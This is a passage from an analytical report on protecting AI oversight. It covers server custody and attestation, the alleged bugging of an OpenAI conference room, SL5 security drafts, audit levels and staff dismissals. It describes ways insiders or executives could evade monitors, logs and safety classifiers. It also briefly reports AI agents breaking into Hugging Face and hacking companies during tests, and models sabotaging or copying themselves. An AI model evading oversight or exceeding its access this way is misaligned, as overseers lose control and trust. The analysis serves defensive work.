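Most of the proposed remedies try to establish who has custody of the server. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what a machine loads as it starts. The cloud provider issues certificates for the TPMs in its data centres. A user checks the TPM's signed statement together with the TEE's attestation, and the design ties both to the same physical machine, so the user learns which program is running and whose data centre it is in. The prototype ran on Intel servers in Google's cloud.

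Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party. They argue that a provider caught attacking its own machines would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. If the link to the TPM fails, the user still has the ordinary protection of the TEE.

The argument about reputation is persuasive for the provider as a company, but less so for a technician who works there. A technician who has a grievance, or whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, does not bear the company's losses. Electrabel, the operator of the Doel 4 reactor, had strong reasons to protect its turbine, but somebody still drained the turbine's oil.

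*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) offers a simpler way to show who manages a machine. Each processor has a unique identifier, which can be read from its attestation or the accompanying certificates. An organisation signs a certificate for every processor it owns, and a checker confirms that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the attestation. The organisation can cancel the certificate when it sells the machine or suspects a problem. The extra check takes about five milliseconds, whereas a TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its statement.

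The method works with TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm, although Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware was available. Existing schemes are narrower. AMD has one intended for cloud providers that use its chips. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft specification, describes Intel's scheme, a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner.

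Any organisation can use TEE Anchor, but Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the certifying organisation's machines, and leaves that organisation responsible for its own security. If an AI company certified the servers in its own building, the certificate would prove that they were held by the people an outsider might want to check, so a certificate from a separate host would be more useful.

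The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads this responsibility among several organisations. They keep an append-only registry of processors and their locations, and a majority has to approve each addition. The evidence can include tamper-evident radio tags and members' visits to the machine. Sakurai considers this costly, and it probably is for a bank that just wants to identify its own servers. For AI oversight, the expense may be justified because the evidence doesn't depend on one organisation's word. But a visit shows only where a machine was that day, so the Alliance, like nuclear inspectors, has to account for what happens between visits.

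### Choosing the host, or using several

Imamura argues that nobody who would benefit from a false result should have physical access to the machine that produces it. A developer could want a forged certificate, for instance, and a dishonest host could want the developer's secrets. He recommends a neutral third party as the host, and considers cloud providers natural candidates because they tightly control their buildings and often do not disclose the buildings' locations.

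Neutral hosts may be hard to find for large AI systems, because few companies have enough suitable computers and many of them have a stake in the results. Apple began using Google's data centres for some of its AI in June 2026. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Google also supplied technology behind the models. Google is therefore not a disinterested host in Imamura's sense, though nothing suggests that it would tamper with the servers.

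Apple's arrangement includes safeguards beyond trust in Google. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak users' data if someone compromised them, the attestation depends on at least two independent suppliers. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer.

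Apple explicitly plans for a skilled attacker with physical access to a server in its data centres. Staff photograph the components at high resolution during manufacturing, then seal each server and activate a switch that detects tampering. When the server arrives, several teams check it again while an outside observer watches. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of these controls. The system also hides who sent each request, so that nobody can direct a chosen person's data to a compromised server, but this measure was not designed to stop someone from misusing a model.

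Another option is to repeat the work on different makers' TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this for audits, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. A regulator could go further and accept a result only if all the TEEs agreed. A false result would then require undermining every one, though this helps much less if all the machines are in the same room. But each extra TEE holds another copy of the secret model and test questions, and a single compromised one could leak them. For checking a safety classifier, where integrity usually matters more than secrecy, the extra protection seems worth that risk.

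### Stronger hardware

Better chips could reduce the need to trust anybody in the building. AMD's current firmware runs a check at start-up in response to one class of attack, and the attestation reports whether the check was completed. Intel (2026) describes a mode for its TEE that adds cryptographic integrity protection to memory encryption. But Sakurai thought that waiting for a robust hardware fix was "not realistic as of 2026". One reason was that Intel had already discontinued a more resistant design for consumer computers, partly because of performance. Servers already in use would also remain unprotected until companies replaced them with ones that had the new chips.

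The remedies depend on the people at the data centre to different degrees:

| Remedy | Main assumption | Reliance on data-centre staff |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud | The provider guards the machines it certifies | High |
| TEE Anchor | The certifying organisation guards its own machines | High |
| Neutral host | The host has no reason to cheat and keeps interested parties out | High, but the staff work for someone else |
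| Several makers' TEEs | Nobody can undermine all of them | Lower if the machines are in different buildings |
| Apple's inspections | Staff, observers and auditors do their jobs | Lower, because they check one another |
| Stronger hardware | Chips can withstand physical attack | Potentially much lower, but no complete solution is available |

From the first three remedies, an outsider mostly learns whose staff to trust. This is useful, especially if those staff work for a company other than the one under scrutiny, but a certificate is not evidence of what people with physical access have done recently.

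A host could suspend a server's certificate if the server went offline without explanation, or if the door system showed a visit that matched no repair order. Users' software would then reject the server's attestations until two people had inspected the server. TEE Anchor already allows an organisation to cancel a certificate, so the main difficulty is getting reliable records of who entered the room and why, which depends on the facility's own rules.

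## Physical access at AI companies: the OpenAI recording device and the SL5 draft

A host can vouch for its servers only if it knows who has had physical access to them. AI companies publish little about who can enter which rooms, but a criminal case involving OpenAI in autumn 2026 made some of this public. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at the company, of hiding it. He has pleaded not guilty.

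The case is about alleged eavesdropping, and Alfozan is not charged with interfering with a log, a monitor or a safety classifier. It matters for oversight because it suggests how far an employee with a badge can get inside an AI company's offices.

### What prosecutors allege

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Executives used the conference room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room or take part in meetings there.

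Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, gives more detail from the FBI agent's affidavit. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room. Around mid-August, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI agent OpenAI provides to staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. In late September, someone using an account linked to Alfozan's wife asked a chatbot for help building a recorder. The complaint does not charge her.

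| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 28 September 2026 | Alfozan allegedly installs the device behind a television |
| 30 September | OpenAI staff find it |
| 5 October | A newly installed camera films a man, whom the FBI identifies as Alfozan, looking behind the television |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him |
| 13 October | He first appears in court, and the complaint becomes public |
| 19 October | A judge orders him held without bail |
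| 6 November | He pleads not guilty |
| 24 November | The same judge allows his release on a $1 million bond |
| January 2027 | His trial is due to start |

He faces one count of using or "endeavoring to use" a device to intercept conversations. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The word "endeavoring" matters because nobody has established that the device recorded anything. OpenAI copied the device's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files. The company and the Justice Department called the files encrypted, but the affidavit says only that they "may have been".

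The complaint also does not say what Alfozan might have wanted to do with a recording, as ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

### "No spy story"

Officials announcing the arrest spoke of foreign threats and people who try to steal American technology. Prosecutors later told the court about Alfozan's Saudi contacts, mainly to argue that he might flee. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. He had also booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby son for 12 October. His wife and son left without him after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors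 say a Saudi military official bought (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). His lawyer said the official was his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court. He was also troubled by a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the whole bond, whatever the amount.

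In November the defence again asked for Alfozan's release. Its motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was over, but Tse granted the motion. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

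Alfozan has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He was to pay half of the bond himself, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)). His trial is set for January (凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026)).

Tse was deciding whether Alfozan would come back to court, not whether he planted the device. His remark does not affect the eavesdropping charge, but it is a good reason not to cite the case as an example of state espionage.

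### Cameras and logs he did not control

The conference room had no camera when someone put the device there. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, according to Gioino, or on about half a dozen occasions, according to the Associated Press. On 28 September he was near it from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. Alfozan worked in the office, so his being near the room proves little. The footage from 5 October is probably more important because it suggests that he knew where the device had been, although it does not show who put it there.

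OpenAI handled the discovery better than Vodafone Greece, which removed the tapping software before the police knew about it. OpenAI called in the FBI and added a camera. The arrest came nine days after the discovery. On 5 October, security staff searched a bag left in a printer room and found Alfozan's wallet, his identification and a second recording device.

The other main evidence is the chatbot logs from OpenAI's internal agent, which include Alfozan's questions about meeting rooms. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. As far as is known, he had no control over these logs or the cameras. An administrator like Ubiquiti's Nickolas Sharp might have controlled the logs, and the head of an office, like Tina Peters in Mesa County,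 might have had the cameras turned off.

It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the questions before the device turned up. Gioino asked the company, but it had not answered. An automatic alert would have been hard to design, because an assistant planning a visit could easily ask which rooms seat six and where partners usually meet. The logs were much more useful once investigators had a suspect and a date.

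### Earlier warnings from staff

Some former employees were not surprised by the discovery. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns, including with top executives and the board, since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Their main complaint was about access to information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred snooping, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Much of the company's research documentation was on GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

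OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said the company invests heavily in defending itself against "insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states", and that its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". That is a fair description of what happened after 30 September, but it is less convincing for the preceding days if an engineer who was not authorised to enter the room could hide a recorder in it.

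The company had already been tightening its security. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, relays a Financial Times report that it had introduced fingerprint scanners, offline computers, and "information tenting", which limits who can see sensitive algorithms and which projects staff can discuss in shared spaces. A fingerprint scanner at the entrance keeps out strangers, but not an engineer who works there. In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

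The staff warnings were mostly about read access. Tampering with oversight usually requires write access, and an employee who can read a monitor's code may not have permission to edit it. Still, reading the code, or overhearing the people responsible for it, gives someone a better idea of what the monitor covers. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' calls for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls would help against both unauthorized reading and tampering, but only a separate rule about changes addresses tampering directly.

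### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels for AI companies. Each is defined by the attackers it should withstand, and RAND gives a rough budget for an attack of each kind:

| Level | Attackers | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an opportunity | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
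| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations, in a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of these, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders first appear as a threat at level 3. But a state can recruit an insider, so a company aiming for SL5, the top level, has to prepare for an employee backed by a foreign intelligence service.

No leading AI company has yet reached Security Level 5 (SL5), which the SL5 Task Force defines as cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security that can withstand the most capable states. The Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice falls short of that level. The Task Force belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, and brings together about 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and government.

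In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of a draft standard, which covers only measures that a company has to start on well before it needs them. Several of these concern buildings and staff. The draft calls for guarded zones and for entry vestibules, small rooms between two doors that typically let people through one at a time. It sorts staff into five levels by the sensitivity of their work and requires two people to be present at all times. It also covers dual authorisation, or two-person control, and signed code.

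### Which measures would have mattered at OpenAI?

The answer depends mostly on whether an executive conference room would have counted as a protected area. If the company had drawn its guarded zones only around machines that hold model weights, none of the draft's physical measures would have applied to the room. The table assumes that the room was inside a zone:

| Measure | Against a hidden recorder | Against tampering with oversight |
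|---|---|---|
| Guarded zones | Would probably have kept out an engineer with no business there | Protect servers and cables, but not settings that people can change from elsewhere |
| Entry vestibules | Would have made it harder to follow a colleague in | The same |
| Staff sensitivity levels | Useful if they decided who could enter | Useful if people who run logs and monitors rank high |
| Two people present | Would have required an accomplice or an inattentive colleague | Useful in a server room |
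| Dual authorisation | Irrelevant, since hiding a recorder needs no computer permission | Very useful if it covers logs, monitors and classifiers |
| Signed code | Irrelevant | Can reveal an unapproved change to a monitor's program |

The physical measures would have helped most in the OpenAI case, but the last two matter more against tampering. A company that responded to the recording device by guarding its executive floor could still let one administrator shorten its logs from home.

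Requiring two people to be present at all times is the strictest of the physical measures, and it would be an odd rule for a conference room, which is empty for much of the day. Locking the door and recording each entry would be cheaper, as would regular searches for hidden devices. Such searches are among the controls in SP 800-53, the general security catalogue of the US standards agency NIST. OpenAI's staff found the recorder within about two days, so searches can work quickly, although a device may record an important meeting before anyone finds it.

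### What the draft leaves out

The draft applies dual authorisation mainly to model weights and cryptographic keys. This makes sense for a standard that grew out of RAND's work on theft. Protecting keys also helps oversight, because a person who controls the signing key can make an altered log look genuine. But an insider may be able to switch off a monitor without access to the weights or a key.

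The draft's ten families of controls also do not include audit and accountability, which is one of the 20 families in SP 800-53. That family covers which events a system should log, who reviews the logs, how to protect them from alteration or deletion, and what should happen if logging fails. Its optional additions include keeping logs on a separate system and requiring two people to approve the deletion of records. These two measures would have addressed much of what went wrong at Ubiquiti.

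The gap is understandable because the draft is about long lead times, so it starts with the building. A company may need years to build a new data centre but can reconfigure its logging in weeks. Later versions could add the rest.

Still, logs also have a long lead time. If investigators in 2028 want to know who changed a classifier in 2026, the company must have been keeping a protected record in 2026, because it can't create one afterwards. Some of the arrangements around logs are also slow to set up, such as hiring a separate team to keep them or negotiating with an outside organisation to hold copies. Logs and these arrangements seem to belong in a draft about long lead times as much as vestibules do.

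The staff levels have a similar problem. A company that ranked its employees by how close they come to the weights could put a log administrator near the bottom. Anthropic's 2025 distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders had this weakness.

NIST published a draft on AI data-centre security, SP 800-239, in July 2026. Physical access to servers matters most in data centres, especially for remote attestation, which is weak against people who can open the machine. But OpenAI's staff found the recorder in an office. The people who set alert thresholds and review flagged conversations also tend to work in offices, so a company needs rules for both places.

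### What companies and the EU promise

Published commitments on insiders also focus more on model weights than on other targets, to varying degrees. Anthropic's two-party control covers access to weights, although its 2026 security goals also include sabotage.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's, with higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It presents these levels as protection against the theft of model weights. The framework separately covers models that might resist human control, but there it treats the model as the threat, not an employee who turns off the model's monitor.

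OpenAI counts insiders among the attackers it defends against, Widmann told Reuters. Information tenting restricts insiders and is the measure most relevant to eavesdropping, because it limits what people discuss where others can hear. However, it does not determine who can alter a log.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for training about insider threats and for background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to the parameters (weights) of unreleased models or to the systems that control that access. It also treats models as possible insiders, since it covers sabotage by a model and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere.

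Two of the code's provisions come close to covering the cases here. One is meant to prevent unauthorised physical access to systems that hold unreleased models, and gives as an example regular inspections of data centres "and other sensitive working environments" for unauthorised people or devices. A company could read this as including an executive conference room, although the provision is meant to protect weights. The other is meant to reduce the risk of sabotage to a model's training and use, for example by checking training data for signs of tampering. Disabling a safety classifier might count as sabotage of a model's use, because the classifier is part of how a company runs the model, but the code does not say this explicitly.

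A company could fill the gap without waiting for a new standard by considering whether each rule about weights should also apply to logs, monitor settings and safety classifiers. It would then require background checks for the people who run the logs and two-party control for any change that shortens them.

### The cost in speed

Security on this scale slows people down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He was describing their priorities without defending them. The objection is still serious, because researchers work faster when they can read one another's code and start experiments without asking. If only one company gives this up, it may lose ground to its rivals.

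Keeping one person in a room around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The two-person rule doubles that to 8.4 people, not counting holiday cover. For a few server rooms, that is a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size, but applying the rule to researchers would be much more disruptive. If 100 of them could work in a protected area only in pairs, and each lost half an hour a day waiting for a partner, the company would lose 50 hours of research a day.

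The SL5 Task Force acknowledges that reaching SL5 while "maintaining productivity and national competitiveness" will take unprecedented coordination among AI companies, data-centre operators and governments. Its main answer to the tension between security and productivity is for companies to prepare for SL5 before they need it. It wants American AI companies to be able to activate SL5 "within 3-6 months of choosing to do ...". A company would build the zones and vestibules now but adopt the most burdensome working rules only when its models became dangerous enough to justify them.

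This is a sensible way to handle measures that are slow to build and expensive to operate, but it has two weaknesses. Someone has to decide to activate SL5, and the commercial pressure against doing so will probably be strongest when the models are most valuable. The company would also spend three to six months with less protection than it had decided it needed. The Task Force thinks that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research.

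The objection is much weaker for controls on oversight, because far fewer people need to change a monitor than use a model. Suppose engineers at a company change its log, monitor and classifier settings 20 times a day, and a second person spends 15 minutes checking each change. The checks would take five hours of work a day across the whole company, and most researchers would never notice the rule.

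As in Mesa County, though, such a rule works only if the second person is free to refuse, and at an AI company both people who must approve ultimately report to the same executives.

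## Audit when a company's leaders could be the tamperers

A company's own controls are weakest against its senior leaders. Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that might question it. They worry that an executive who suddenly controls a far more capable model might give it a secret loyalty. An executive could use the same powers to reduce what a monitor covers.

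An order from a company's leaders also complicates the definition of tampering, which depends on proper approval. If an engineer switches off a classifier on the chief executive's orders, the records will contain a change and a matching approval, and an investigator who compares them will find nothing wrong. To count as proper, approval must therefore follow a rule that the chief executive cannot waive alone, such as a requirement to tell the board or an outside body.

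Companies sometimes run models with safeguards off. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic said its Claude models lacked the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Nobody has suggested that either decision was tampering, since testers often need to see what a model can do without its safeguards. But outsiders learned of both decisions from the companies, after something had gone wrong.

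Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest to AI oversight because the company cheated on tests. Its diesel cars contained software that kept emissions low in the laboratory and let them rise on the road, and the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US claims. An AI auditor who examines only the system a company hands over could be misled in the same way.

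Executives usually need somebody else to make the change, so at least one other person knows, as in Mesa County. Junior researchers, by contrast, work directly on the models and attract less attention, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Catching an executive therefore depends more on whether the people who carried out the order can report it.

### An allegation at the US labour board

In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, an IT employee at the US National Labor Relations Board, made a sworn disclosure to Congress about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. He alleged that DOGE officials had received accounts with the highest level of access to the agency's systems, and that staff had been told to keep no record of these accounts. He also reported an unusual amount of data leaving the network. The agency's spokesman denied that DOGE had requested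 or received access, and said that an internal investigation had found no breach.

The two sides disagree about whether the access existed. Logs would normally settle this, but the allegation includes missing log entries, so their absence is consistent with both sides' claims. A protected copy of the record of new accounts, held by another body, could have supported Berulis or cleared the officials he accused.

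### What an auditor sees at each level

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check AI companies' safety and security claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor must take on trust. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in the demand for them, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

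Suppose that a chief executive has the monitor on internal AI agents ignore one research team's accounts, and asks the engineers not to mention it. The proposal does not discuss this example, so the last column is an inference from its general descriptions:

| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Would the change come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks | Several versions of a model, an overview of its safeguards, a few key staff | Most of what the company says | Very unlikely |
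| AAL-2, months | Samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Only if a sample covered that team or somebody spoke up |
| AAL-3, years | Any system, process or decision; safety-related messages; continuous monitoring data | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Probably, unless someone had also altered the auditor's data |
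| AAL-4, continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, attestations from hardware and unannounced inspections | The hardware supply chain and the cryptographic tools are sound | Very likely, even if leaders tried to hide it |

In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor already verifies that the system under examination is the one in actual use, which would help against Volkswagen's trick. The company could still change the system after the audit. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift", and their examples include relaxing a filter's threshold and swapping in a different safety classifier. Their remedy is a certificate that lists the settings it depends on and is flagged or downgraded when they change materially. An executive who loosened a classifier would then put the certificate at risk, without anyone having to prove bad intent. This is difficult to apply because there is no consensus yet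 on which changes are material.

The step from AAL-3 to AAL-4 matters most for tampering by leaders, because AAL-4 is the first level designed on the assumption that the company may be cheating. An AAL-3 auditor can detect most concealment but assumes that the company's monitoring works as intended, which is in doubt when leaders could be the tamperers. According to the proposal, AAL-3 would miss only "extremely sophisticated deception" involving compromised monitoring. Compromising the monitoring would take sophistication from an outside attacker, but executives whose own staff run it might need to give only one instruction.

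AAL-4 is also the furthest from being ready. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both of these recommended levels, the auditor assumes that the company's leaders are honest.

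A company could adopt part of AAL-4 early by keeping a tamper-evident log of changes to monitors, classifiers and retention periods. This would be a small project, unlike logging the company's whole infrastructure, and the methods have existed for years. If an outside witness held the roots of that log, an AAL-2 auditor could read the full history of changes instead of a sample. The executive's order would appear in the log as a change to the monitor's coverage, whatever the engineers said in interviews. This works only if the system logs every change, including those made in a hurry or by hand.

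Leaders with something to hide may refuse to show it to auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditors may. Such an inference hurts the company only if an insurer, regulator or large customer acts on the auditor's opinion. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because the company usually pays them and decides whether to rehire them. Even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may expect future work to depend on it. Proposed safeguards include banning lead auditors from owning shares in the company, limiting how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client, and setting standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

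### Auditors who answer to the board

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) starts with internal audit, a standard department in banks and listed companies that checks whether the organisation's own controls work. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board so that the managers being audited cannot quietly suppress a finding.

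This reporting line is the main protection against tampering by executives, but it depends on the quality of the board. If the chief executive also controls who sits on the board, the line leads back to the person it was meant to bypass. Gomez and colleagues mention an earlier warning about preserving real independence in fast-moving, founder-led companies, a description that fits much of the AI industry. They don't offer a complete solution, and there may not be one within a single company.

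The auditors can be employees, an outside firm or both. Employees know the systems and can return to a problem month after month. They also work under the company's existing security rules, so sensitive material can stay inside the company. But they may be checking controls that they or their friends designed, and an executive could keep their findings from outsiders if the board agreed.

An outside firm has less to fear from the chief executive, although it may hope to sell the company other services. Its main weakness is that it does not know which team built the monitor or how engineers get around it in practice, and it may see only what the company chooses to share. An executive could hide a change by leaving the affected system off the list given to the firm.

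In the mixed arrangement, which Gomez and colleagues favour for its flexibility, a chief audit executive on the staff brings in specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with the executive, while the specialists work from validated answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk mostly in this way, relying on the company's responses to detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the underlying evidence directly. This protects secrets well, but if the chief audit executive gives in to pressure, the specialists may endorse a false account.

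All three arrangements fail if auditors see only documents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 breach but had not fixed known weaknesses. An organisation chart and a monitoring policy would look the same before and after an executive had the monitor's coverage narrowed. To detect the change, auditors need to interview the people who run the monitor and inspect its settings and logs. If a company withholds this access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state that they can give only limited assurance.

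Internal auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year, so a monitor could be off for three months between two visits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and starts only after somebody suspects a problem. Continuous automatic checks would be much faster, but executives could have altered the checking software too.

Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. They are right, but an internal team may be more likely to hear about an executive's order to tamper. It would be useful to give that team the right to take a finding about an executive to the outside auditor without the board's permission. Otherwise, the people most likely to discover the tampering may have nowhere to report it if the board sides with the chief executive.

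### Reports to a regulator

A company with no auditor may still have to tell a regulator about its models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies should report about models used by their own staff, often weeks or months before release. The reports are designed to satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Companies would report every three months, and within 14 days if something undermined their earlier argument that a model was safe to use.

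For insiders, the report would cover means, motive and opportunity. Means are what a person could do with the model but not with a public one. Evidence about motive includes background checks and past security violations. Opportunity covers how many people have each kind of access, how many can use versions with reduced safety filters, whether the company logs every use, and which actions need more than one person's approval. Because these details would help a malicious insider, Delaney and colleagues want them in a confidential annex that only regulators see.

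The list works better for employees than for their leaders. A founder never went through a pre-hiring check, and an executive with few formal permissions may barely appear in the access counts despite being able to order almost anything. A regulator could also ask who can override each control and how often they did so in the past quarter. The two state laws call for companies to address the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", which doesn't cover a chief executive doing the same.

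The company also writes the report itself. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting is no substitute for technical safeguards, and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive. A quarterly report still commits the company to a dated statement. If the company reported in March that it logged all internal use, and an auditor later finds a gap from February, its leaders can't claim that nobody had asked them about logging.

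### OpenAI as a test

OpenAI has given outsiders more access than these proposals could assume. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, an outside review METR published in October 2026, found gaps in how the company monitored its internal AI agents. The same month, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

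The testing lasted three weeks, about as long as an AAL-1 audit, but the testers had much deeper access than that level provides. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's leaders had concealed the gaps. The review shows that outsiders can find real faults in a monitoring system when a company cooperates, but an AAL-4 audit is meant for a different situation.

It is less clear how freely staff can talk to auditors. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation.

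OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

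The researchers give a different account. Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, says that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that senior people knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three deny leaking to the press.

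Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers have an interest in their version being believed, and a company can have good reasons to dismiss someone for mishandling secrets and to keep the details private. The accounts are also more compatible than the public argument suggests. Both sides may have been sincere, Korbak in believing that he was doing his job and OpenAI in believing that he had shared too much, especially since the letter says the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along.

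The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. An engineer deciding whether to answer an auditor's question knows that the auditor's main contact lost his job, but not why. The letter describes former colleagues as "afraid to speak", but it is the only evidence for this. Its most practical request is that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule would also protect the company, which could then point to the clause an employee had broken. An audit contract could go further by letting auditors interview anyone they choose without a manager present, and by requiring the company to tell them why it dismissed anyone they worked with.

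In the letter, the researchers also ask OpenAI to keep the public promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to narrow that access. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

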